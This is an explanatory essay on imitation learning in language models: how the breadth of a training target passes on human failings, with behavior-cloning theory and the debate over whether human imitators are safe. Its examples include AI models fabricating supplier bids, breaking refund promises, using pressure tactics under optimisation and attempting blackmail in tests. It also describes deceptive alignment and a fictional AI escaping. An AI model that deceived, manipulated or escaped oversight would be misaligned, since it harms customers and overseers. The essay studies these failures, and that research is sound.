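# How the breadth of an imitation target shapes the failures a model inherits

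## What a model can be trained to imitate

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it by giving it examples or scoring its attempts, rather than by writing its rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers to bring the output closer to what they want. Most of the examples come from people, directly or indirectly, so in choosing them, developers also choose, sometimes without noticing, whom the model will resemble. A model's *imitation target* is the behaviour, role, person or population whose outputs it learns to reproduce. Targets range from narrow ones, such as one clerk's yes-or-no decisions, to broad ones, such as all of a person's behaviour.

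People have useful skills, but they also lie, flatter and bully. Does a model that becomes competent by copying people also learn these behaviors, and does it learn more of them when the imitation target is broader?

Imitation is a common way to train models. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano observes that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exceptions on his list are game-playing programs and reinforcement learning, where a system is trained to maximize a score instead. Modern language models are trained with both approaches.

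### How training works, and whom it copies

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the network goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the network's parameters. The model picks up a lot of unspoken know-how this way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A model will probably write something professional and conciliatory, though no programmer ever defined "conciliatory", because its training text held many such refusals. A pre-trained model imitates everyone who wrote the text and, in effect, everyone they wrote about, including fictional characters, some of them swindlers. This is about the widest imitation target available, and nobody chose its members individually.

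*Supervised fine-tuning* uses much more selective data. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to make those replies more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as imitating expert behaviour and relates it closely to *behavior cloning*, the older term for learning actions from demonstrations without a reward. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Fine-tuning raises the average of log π(y | x) over pairs in which the demonstrator wrote y. This average depends only on how probable the model makes the demonstrator's replies, not on whether they were honest or worked.

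A model can be trained to imitate another model as well as a person. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out long research tasks, reports that expert demonstrations cost so much to collect by hand that developers often generate them with a stronger model, or with the model itself in repeated rounds. A model trained this way can still inherit human habits indirectly, through the model that produced the demonstrations.

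*Reinforcement learning* does not use a demonstrator. The model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the same notation, training raises the average of a reward r(x, y) over the model's replies. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, separates preference tuning, which uses a learned judge of what people like, from training with verifiable rewards, which uses a program such as a unit test. A learned judge does copy people in a sense, but it copies their ratings rather than their conduct, and a unit test does not copy people at all. Training against a score like the unit test's gives the model a *narrow task objective*, such as passing tests, winning games or completing sales, which the model can meet without acting like a human.

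Many of the models people use were trained in all of these ways, one after another, which makes it hard to tell afterwards where a bad habit came from.

### A refund desk, and what breadth means

Suppose an online shop wants help with refunds and has years of records to train on.

The narrowest option is a model that only predicts whether a refund is due. If the labels come from a program that applies the written policy, the model doesn't imitate anyone. If they come from past decisions by staff, it imitates those decisions, including any bias in them. For example, if staff turned down customers with clumsy English more often than the policy allowed, the model could learn to do the same, though it couldn't learn to pressure anyone because it only outputs yes or no.

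Or the shop could train a model on its agents' refund replies. The model could then pick up the agents' manner, such as apologising and asking for the order number first, but also their habit of offering store credit before mentioning cash, or the white lie that "the system won't let me". Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a real tool of about this scope at a software firm's help desk, where it suggested replies and human agents decided whether to send them. Its makers did more than copy past replies. They fine-tuned a GPT model on support conversations labelled by outcome, flagged the ones that top performers had handled, and then trained the model further to favour empathy and avoid unprofessional language. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour, and weaker agents' chats began to read more like those of stronger ones, which suggests that the tool passed on some of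 what good agents do.

The ambitious option is to imitate the shop's best salesperson in everything she does, including calls, emails, haggling with suppliers and reports to the boss. When a customer asks this model for a refund, it may talk them out of it, as she does. It could pick up her patience and her memory for names, but also her pressure tactics, if she uses any. In *Selling in the Wild*, a trial of a commercial sales agent, Tannenbaum (2026) lists the usual ones: false scarcity ("only two left"), false urgency and invented social proof. These are forms of *manipulation*, which means influencing someone through deception, pressure or exploited weakness instead of through reasons they could accept. The model could also pick up behavior unrelated to refunds, such as how she treats her manager in a bad quarter.

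*Breadth* has three dimensions: how many situations the data cover, how much of a person they capture (one skill, a job role, or a whole character), and how many kinds of people or characters they contain. These dimensions can vary independently. The salesperson model covers many situations and a whole character, but only one person. The reply model covers one situation, but may draw on hundreds of agents, both honest and dishonest. Pre-training text covers nearly every situation and kind of person, but contains only fragments of most individuals.

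*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) is an early statement of part of this. It defines a mimetic model as one that learns from a specific individual's data and simulates that individual in new situations. Chess engines that did this for particular players already existed. The paper distinguishes three properties of these models: *fidelity* (how accurately the model matches its target), *modality* (whether it outputs, say, text or chess moves) and *generality*, "the breadth of scenarios and domains" it can capture. Generality corresponds to the situations dimension. Fidelity is not quite the same as how much of the person is copied, because a chess model could match a grandmaster's every move without capturing any of her temper. The paper does not consider the variety of people imitated, since a mimetic model has one target by definition. Arguing from imagined cases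 rather than measurements, McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected ethical problems to grow with both fidelity and generality. They also warned that a model might adopt or even amplify its target's biases, as when a man prone to offensive comments sends copies of himself onto dating sites.

### Narrow data can teach a wide lesson

The breadth of the training data does not determine what a model learns from it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small open models on a very narrow dataset of 16,000 short factual questions, half about facts already familiar to the model and half about unfamiliar ones. The model first learned the question format and got 93 per cent right on a separate set of familiar questions. As it then learned the new facts, that score fell by about 15 points. The score held steady when the researchers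 left out the unfamiliar facts.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main reason learning new facts causes a model to make mistakes about others is interference between items the network stores in similar ways. Learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece caused the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new "places" had random codes for names, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Behavior cloning is another possible explanation, since every training example contains an answer and the model therefore learns to answer whether it knows or not. But if that were the main cause, the subject of the new facts should not matter. The damage depended on similarity within the network, which need not match the boundary a developer draws around a dataset.

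That result is about facts, but conduct can spread too. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes produces broadly harmful behaviour, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. One theory, the persona selection model, is that this happens because training data select a *persona*, a consistent character that the model shows across tasks.

### Where a failure comes from

A model trained on people gets some of its failures from them, but not all. An *inherited failure* is one the model shows because the people or characters it imitates show it, like the refund agents' white lie. A *copying error* is a failure that the demonstrator does not have and that comes from imperfect imitation, as when the model reproduces the agents' confident tone without their knowledge of the policy and invents a deadline. A *failure found by optimisation* is one that training produces because it earns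 reward, whether or not any demonstrator showed it. For example, a model rewarded for keeping payouts low may learn to ask for the receipt a fourth time, because by then customers give up.

*Hallucination*, the field's word for a confident, plausible falsehood, can come from all of these. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it through training. Models inherit part of it by repeating misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the training text.

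But they also prove that errors would appear even if the training text contained none. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and under their assumptions the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on that classification task. For example, no pattern lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. (Facts seen once are a good stand-in for facts never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.) The result holds for a model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, which pre-training tends to produce, but not for a model that always answers "I don't know". The people who wrote the text knew the birthdays they wrote down, so these are copying errors. *Large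 Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes another kind of copying error, in which behaviour that looks reliable when the model continues an expert's text can become brittle when it has to continue its own.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who optimises for such tests trains the model to bluff, even if no demonstrator ever bluffed. They propose stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90 per cent.

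The categories can overlap. *EvoEmo* (2025), a project that evolves emotional strategies for AI agents haggling over price, argues that optimisation can select manipulative tactics a model has already learned. The model picks up phrases like "limited time offer" from films and sales manuals during pre-training, and the search for a better price finds the ones that work. A useful test is whether the failure would have appeared without the reward.

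Tannenbaum fine-tuned a model on sellers' turns from 4.6 million commercial conversations. He also trained it to prefer turns that came before progress towards a sale over turns that came before a stall, and added examples that taught it constraints, such as giving no discounts outside the shop's policy. He tested versions with and without each part of this training on simulated selling and on a benchmark of retail tasks governed by store policy.

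| Version | Selling score (0–10) | Policy benchmark (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.73 | 65 |
| Copies sellers' turns | 6.51 | 70 |
| Also prefers turns that led to progress | 7.13 | 58 |
| Also trained on constraint examples | 7.01 | 73 |

Copying sellers improved both scores. The policy score dropped only once training began to favour whatever moved the sale along. The failure therefore seems to come from optimisation rather than imitation, although the preferred turns also came from conversations, so some seller may well have shown the behaviour first. These results call for caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that makes the agent, and because a lower score on this benchmark could reflect clumsier handling of store software as well as broken rules. In live use, auditors found prohibited pressure tactics in only 0.01 per cent of the agent's turns, but the agent also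 had instructions and filters against them, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of imitation alone.

Leading models rarely come with such a breakdown. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year of trading, promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then did not pay it. It finished with $8,017, well ahead of its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a newer model averaged a record $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. The models may have absorbed this behaviour from stories about crooked shopkeepers, learned it from earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded cutting corners, or taken a blunt instruction literally, and the bank balance doesn't show which.

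### The bundling claim

The *bundling claim* is that human-like failings come with human-like competence. In its weak form, the claim is that a model trained to copy people broadly, with no further intervention, picks up their failings along with their skills. In its strong form, the claim is that no filtering or later training can remove the failings and keep the skills.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, come close to the weak form. They argue that training on human preferences and values produces the behaviour developers ask for, but that it may become difficult to get specific behaviours without broader human-like patterns, such as validating users when validation harms them. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project that trains models to reproduce human psychology, including biases and antagonism, describes a tension between safety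 and fidelity, because a model that expresses such traits authentically may also produce manipulative content. It recommends adding safety training before any wider deployment, which makes sense only if the strong form is at least partly false.

Evidence against the weak form of the claim would be a model that copies people broadly, gets no corrective training, matches their competence, and manipulates clearly less than the people it copied. A subtler problem would arise if models trained purely by reward manipulated just as much. The failings might then still accompany imitation, but imitation would not be their cause.

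One clear case of a model with the human skill but not the human failing would be enough to refute the strong form, provided the failing stays absent in unfamiliar situations and when nobody seems to be checking. Tannenbaum's constraint examples are a small step in that direction. They raised the policy score from 58 to 73 and lowered the selling score by 0.12 points, which is within the statistical uncertainty. However, refusing to invent a discount is easy to separate from selling well, while reading a customer's mood is not, because honest sellers and manipulators both depend on it. *EvoEmo* reports that the haggling agents could recognise a buyer's emotions and used this ability mostly to choose when to apply pressure.

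## Which errors copying passes on, in theory

Imitation learning is the study of how to train a system from demonstrations. Researchers developed most of its theory for robots, cars and video games, but it also covers language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. The theory helps with the bundling claim because it separates the demonstrator's own errors from those that copying adds.

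### The cloning loss

Suppose the training data record a demonstrator at work, as a long list of situations x and the action a taken in each. Behavior cloning looks for the model π that makes this number, the *loss*, as small as possible:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | x)

The loss sums a term for each recorded step. An action the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. So the loss rises sharply when the model all but rules out something the demonstrator did.

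In one recurring situation at the refund desk, a customer asks for cash. In 1,000 such records, the agents told the truth 700 times and falsely said "the system won't let me" 300 times. If the model gives the lie probability q, its loss is −700 log(1 − q) − 300 log q. Setting the derivative to zero gives 700/(1 − q) = 300/q, so q = 0.3. A model that lied either more or less often than the agents would have a higher loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cloning reproduces each behaviour, including failures, as often as it occurs in the records.

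A model trained on records from many demonstrators learns the average of their answer distributions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model sampling from this average can't outscore the best demonstrator if each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's expected score is then the average of the demonstrators' expected scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

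The weak form of the bundling claim is therefore close to a theorem for an ideal copy. Real models differ from an ideal copy in some ways that add failures and others that remove them.

### How small mistakes compound

A cloned model trains on situations the demonstrator got into, but when it is used, it faces situations its own earlier actions produced. For example, a model that imitates a careful driver may drift towards the verge. The driver never drifted, so the training data has no examples of how to steer back.

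*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a model can do than the demonstrator it copies. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε be the model's average chance per step of choosing a different action, measured in situations the demonstrator visits. Until its first slip, the model is on the demonstrator's path, so its chance of slipping anywhere is at most the sum of the T separate chances, which is εT. After a slip, the training data may offer no guidance, and at worst the model incurs the full loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The model's expected loss therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT × T = εT².

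With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of a slip is at most 0.1 and a slip adds at most 100 to the total loss, so the bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

A task can come very close to this worst case. In an example from Janson's (2024) lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, all the risk falls on the first step, where one wrong turn leads to a dead end. With the same numbers, the demonstrator earns 99 points and the model has a 10 per cent chance of earning none, so it loses 9.9 points on average. If the slips were spread evenly over the 100 steps, the average loss would be about 4.9, even if the model could never recover from a slip.

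The standard remedy is to train the model on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with ordinary cloning. The model then acts, an expert marks the right action in each situation the model reached, and the developers add these corrections to the data and retrain. They repeat this cycle many times. At the refund desk, a supervisor would read the model's half-botched conversations and write what a good agent would say next.

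Suppose that after this training the model errs at rate ε in situations it reaches itself, and that one wrong action costs at most u if the expert takes over afterwards. To compare the model with the expert, imagine replacing one with the other a step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that they disagree at that step, so T replacements change it by at most uεT. With u = 1 the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. (DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant, because it runs for a limited number of rounds.)

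The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the states the model's own mistakes lead to than in those the demonstrator visits, and where a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10. Still, sixteen years after the method was introduced, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

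Both bounds measure the model against the demonstrator, who may perform badly. A model that lies exactly when the salesperson lies has an ε of zero. Compounding comes only from errors in copying, so a developer could eliminate it without removing any of the failures the model inherited from the demonstrator.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The εT² bound led researchers to distrust cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this quadratic penalty disappears under certain conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss above, whereas older analyses often just counted mismatches. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Some setting of those parameters must also reproduce the demonstrator exactly.

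If the demonstrator is also consistent, the model's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward the task can pay, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T doesn't appear, although R may grow with it.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because ε is no longer fixed. A longer demonstration has more steps to learn from, so ε, the error per step, falls as the task gets longer, and the guaranteed limit on the chance of an error anywhere in the task stays the same. Suppose that limit is 0.1 for a task of 100 steps, with a worst-case cost of 10. For a task of 1,000 steps and the same number of demonstrations, the limit is still 0.1, and the worst-case cost is 100. If ε had stayed at 0.001, the bound would have reached 1,000, the maximum possible cost.

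Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better in every case. In their experiments, the shortfall did not grow with task length when clones controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game, but it did grow when they closed nested brackets, where longer strings needed a more complex model.

People fit these conditions poorly for two reasons. First, they are inconsistent, and when every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to copy an inconsistent demonstrator can again grow with the square of the length. Second, they are complicated, so the model may be unable to reproduce them under any setting of its parameters. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this second case, called *misspecification*, and give the distribution of all text on the internet as an example of a target too complex for a limited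 model. They proved that any training objective that sums a loss over tokens can then produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length. A different method avoids this in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that cloning deteriorates over long tasks more because of misspecification than because of a shortage of data.

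*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length for robots whose movements vary continuously. Language models avoid this because they produce discrete tokens, for which the growth is at most polynomial.

### Shared mistakes and individual ones

A trained model assigns probabilities to actions, and its developers decide how to pick one. They can sample, so that an action with probability 0.3 is picked 30 per cent of the time, or always take the most likely action. A setting called *temperature* covers the range between these options. A temperature of 1 means plain sampling, and values near 0 mean almost always taking the most likely action. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

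The choice greatly affects which failures a model inherits. Suppose 100 demonstrators each blunder 30 per cent of the time, every one in a different way. The trained model assigns the right action a probability of 0.7 and each blunder only 0.003. If instead 60 per cent of the demonstrators make the same mistake and the rest act correctly, the model assigns that mistake a probability of 0.6.

| Demonstrators | Mistakes when sampling | At temperature 0.5 | Taking the most likely action |
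|---|---|---|---|
| Each blunders 30% of the time, in a different way | 30% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 60% share one mistake | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Always taking the most likely action works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. It removes the blunders particular to individual demonstrators, but where most of them make the same mistake, the model makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at a low temperature can let a model outperform its best demonstrator in this way, and tested the idea on chess games, which a later section covers.

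In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and wrong about the rest at random, and fine-tuned a small language model on their output. The model got over 80 per cent right when it gave its most likely answer, but with plain sampling its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The experts' errors were independent by design, whereas people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues note.

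A model that copies many sales agents may or may not inherit their manipulation. It is unlikely to repeat a lie that one agent made up, but it may repeat a line that half the staff learned from the same sales course. False scarcity and false urgency are common enough to have names, which suggests that many agents use them. Wording also matters, because a language model predicts words rather than intentions. If 60 per cent of agents lie in fifty different wordings and the other 40 per cent tell the truth in the same words, the most likely reply is the true one.

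Breadth can also help because people tend to write more about what they know, so a model answering a question about contracts draws mostly on text by lawyers. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat every individual expert by weighting people in each context by how often they speak there. The same weighting applies to conduct. If the shop's pushiest agents handled most of the difficult refunds, the model would learn to be pushy in those cases, even if most of the staff were gentle.

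Changing the temperature removes failings particular to individual demonstrators and leaves the skill, which counts against the strong form of the bundling claim for those failings. It does not remove failings that most demonstrators share.

### A robot that learns only to fail

Sometimes a model can copy a person's failures more easily than the person's successes. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a human showing a robot how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does.

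Suppose we measure imitation by the chance that the human and the robot do the same thing on a given trial. A slow success never matches anything the human does, so the two match only when both fail. If the robot fails with probability q, the chance of a match is 0.05 × q. This is highest when q = 1, so the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the gap between two distributions, gives the same answer when computed from the robot's side. It averages the logarithm of (robot's probability ÷ human's probability) over what the robot does. The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but any slow success makes the divergence infinite because the human never stacks slowly. Constant failure gives log(1/0.05), or about 3, because the human fails 5% of the time.

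The result depends on the measure. The cloning loss corresponds to the KL divergence averaged over the human's behaviour, which is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human usually succeeds quickly and the robot never can. If the robot succeeded quickly in even 1 per cent of its attempts, the cloning loss would be lowest when it tried 95 per cent of the time and failed on purpose the other 5 per cent. So the case is a stronger warning about methods that reward a model for being hard to tell from a human than about ordinary pre-training.

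The robot example also makes inherited failures harder to distinguish from copying errors. The collapse is a failure of the human's, but the robot's limited ability raises its rate from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. Christiano expects such limits in any rich domain, since machines and people differ in what they can do. A salesperson's pressure lines might likewise be easier for a language model to reproduce than her judgement about what a customer needs.

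Christiano suggests training for a result instead, such as a stacked pile or a high mark from a human rater. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner that can't avoid every mistake has to try things out to discover which ones are serious. But training for a result can also lead to failures found by optimisation.

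### Copying the action without the reason

A model can also match everything a demonstrator did but get the reasons wrong, which is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car brakes.

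More information therefore made the driving worse. de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the models given the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving-simulator results in which a model that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator more accurately than one that couldn't, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread between runs). Low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right thing.

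Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. In those experiments the model had access to every relevant variable, so with unlimited and varied data and a flexible enough model, cloning would find the right rule. They see the failure as another case of the drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed, in which the model relies on a clue that its own actions then make unreliable. The disagreement bears on whether more demonstrations would fix the problem.

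Both sides agree that they would not when the data omit the reason. Suppose the shop's salesperson writes "only two left" only when her stock screen shows two, and the training data contain her messages but not the screen. The model can learn how often she writes the line and to what sort of customer, but it can't learn when the line is true. It will then write the line when it is false, which she never did. From outside, this error looks just like manipulation learned from the staff, but improving the staff's conduct would not prevent it.

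*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more recent instances, such as self-driving cars that stay stopped because they were already stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle instead of a spoken instruction. Each failure has needed its own fix or expensive expert corrections, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

### What should change as the target broadens

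The effect of broadening an imitation target depends on whether it adds more kinds of people or more of one person's behaviour. Copying more kinds of people should make a model more competent than most of them and help it avoid their individual mistakes, at least at low temperature, but the vices they share remain. Copying more of one person adds habits that a narrower record would have left out, and there is no data from other people to average them out.

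Adding situations can both reduce errors and increase them. Broad records are more likely to include mistakes and recoveries. Spencer and colleagues show that if the model never visits a situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator did, the extra cost is at most CuεT. With C = 5, u = 1 and the numbers used earlier, that is 0.5 instead of 10. But a wider range of behaviour is harder for any given model to represent, and errors start to grow with length again under that condition.

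These results assume a fixed task, one measure of performance, and demonstrations of that same task. The cloning loss covers only situations in the records, so two models could have the same loss on refund replies and behave quite differently when writing the quarterly report. If the agents told customers that "the system won't let me", the formulas give the rate at which a good copy will tell customers the same thing, but not the rate at which it will lie to its manager.

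## Whether an imitation of a whole person would be safe

A model that copies a whole person will meet situations that nobody recorded, and researchers disagree about what it would do in them. Some think imitation is among the safest ways to build a very capable system. Others expect a copy of a person to have a person's drives, with more speed and reach than any person has had.

### The appeal of a copycat

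Christiano's essay on Arbital considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. The attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to understand its inner workings to see why. Christiano answers the objection that a copycat can't outdo its user by proposing that the user work with the help of an existing AI and that the next AI copy the two of them together.

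Cohen (2019), in the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, turned the idea into a plan. Developers would put a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and other material, record whatever they typed in response, and train a model on the records. Developers could then run very many copies, much faster than a human thinks. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a more dangerous kind of AI. This imitation target covers many situations and much of each person, but only a few people, whom the developers choose.

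Christiano himself concluded that a copycat isn't guaranteed to be safe. A machine can't match a person exactly, and what it does instead depends on how its training handles the mismatch, as with the robot that learns to knock its blocks over. So any argument that imitation is safe has to hold for imperfect copies.

### The case that a good copy would not end humanity

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good imitator of people very probably wouldn't take control of humanity and then let it die out. They assume that an advanced imitation learner will imitate people well. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A model that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a real person.

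The conclusion is only about extinction, and it applies only to models trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about systems that plan over the long term for a reward, because developers train those to be competent rather than human-like. They want regulators to restrict these planners without burdening imitators. They argue that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain, step by step, how the training misses that target.

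### Whether a copied planner could lose its limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model that learns to reproduce their decisions will probably contain a planning process of its own. That process won't exactly match the human one and may have different goals. A planner with the wrong goals may seek power as a means to achieve them.

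In Krueger's example, a person may plan over a bounded period, or want only so much of something, while the model infers the same planner without the bound. The shop's salesperson, for instance, plans to the end of the quarter and relaxes once she has met her target. A model might learn to maximise sales without learning either limit. Krueger later explained that he expected this because unlimited planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations. He was unsure how much the problem mattered. He wrote that the mistakes might be harmless, or that developers might choose a type of model that can't plan.

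Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. The salesperson's records are full of decisions that an unlimited planner would have made differently. She goes to lunch, lets small deals drop and spends ten minutes on a customer's dog. A model that predicted relentless selling would get these decisions wrong. A model that planned like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones could still fit the data, but Cohen and Hutter call that account "curiously cumbersome". A developer also couldn't easily collect only optimal decisions by accident, since people generally can't recognise which decisions are optimal.

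They also think the objection confuses two kinds of competence. The training data contain careful human work, such as hours spent on the wording of a paper, but nobody in the data has seized the world's resources just to be sure of achieving a goal, as the feared planner would.

In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called an early version of this reply "a very good argument" but didn't fully accept it. He pictured neural networks learning in jumps, so that a network might discover planning in general before it learned the human restrictions, leaving a dangerous period in between. That period matters more if developers keep training the model while it is in use than if the model is still training on recordings, when it can't yet act on its plans.

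A planner that waited for deployment would be harder to dismiss. *Deceptive alignment*, another of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut, describes such a planner: a goal-directed part of the network that imitates people well during training so that it survives to pursue its own goals later. They reply that, during training, this part would have nothing useful to do except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should replace that part with something simpler. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on how the network is built.

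### A model that takes itself for a character

Branwen (2022), in the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, imagines a different route to disaster. A model in training reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. Clippy's circumstances resemble its own, and the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions, so it gives the idea a probability of 0.001 per cent. It begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, treats those actions as evidence that it is Clippy, and raises the probability to 0.1 per cent. Eventually it breaks out through a badly coded website.

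The fictional model trains on rewards as well as imitation, so it isn't a pure imitator. It acts on a tiny probability because Clippy's plan ends with control of the reward, which makes even a small chance of success enormously valuable. A pure imitator doesn't weigh probabilities by reward. If it gave a 0.1 per cent chance to the next words being Clippy's, it would write Clippy's words about 0.1 per cent of the time.

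Cohen and Hutter make two replies to the idea when no reward is involved. First, a model trained on human writing has little reason to think that its words come from inside a story about a superintelligence, because people on Earth wrote them. Someone would have to set up such a story deliberately, as the makers of the ChaosGPT project did. Second, even if someone did, the model would be imitating a human author. Human authors don't know how to conquer the real world, so their stories about a machine conquering a fictional one wouldn't contain a working plan.

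The second reply is weaker for crimes that are easier to commit. A novelist can't write a working plan for world conquest but can write a usable blackmail letter. If the model controls an email account, the letter does the same harm whether or not it is part of a story. The reply also assumes that the model knows only what one author knows, but models that learn from many people can outperform each of them on some tasks.

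### People have never had that much power

Nobody has ever taken control of humanity, but that may be from lack of ability rather than lack of desire. A commenter raised this objection after Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum. If people lacked the ability, we can't tell from history what they would do with it, or what a much more powerful copy of them would do.

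Another participant answered that most people lose interest in extra wealth long before they could rule the world. The participant added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good copy should too, and that many separate copies could keep one another in check. The original commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because copying people seemed unlikely to give the imitators enormous power. That is weaker reassurance, especially for a plan like Cohen's, whose whole appeal is that the copies are fast and numerous.

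Readers of *Just Imitate Humans?* had raised similar worries. One wrote that humans are "reasonably benign" when they don't have much more power than others, and expected a group of accelerated copies to become a clique hostile to real people. Another pointed out that a copy would have to plan as something that can duplicate itself and think faster with more computing power, but can never get a hug. The cloning loss is measured only on recorded situations, and no recorded human has been in that position.

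The claim that few people would accept extinction holds up better, because it concerns what people want rather than what they can do. Almost nobody wants their own family dead. But many rulers have oppressed people without killing everyone.

The variety of people in the imitation target also matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 would seize power if they could, and each copy behaves like a person drawn at random. Among 1,000 independent copies, the probability that at least one would seize power is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Copying a few carefully chosen people reduces that risk, but a model trained on text from the whole internet starts by imitating a much more varied population.

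Even if the argument about extinction succeeds, it doesn't cover ordinary wrongdoing. People lie, blackmail and exploit one another, so a good imitation of people in general will sometimes do the same. A perfect copy of the shop's salesperson would meet Cohen and Hutter's standard and still use all her pressure tactics. Leading models have attempted blackmail in tests, although their training used reward as well as imitation.

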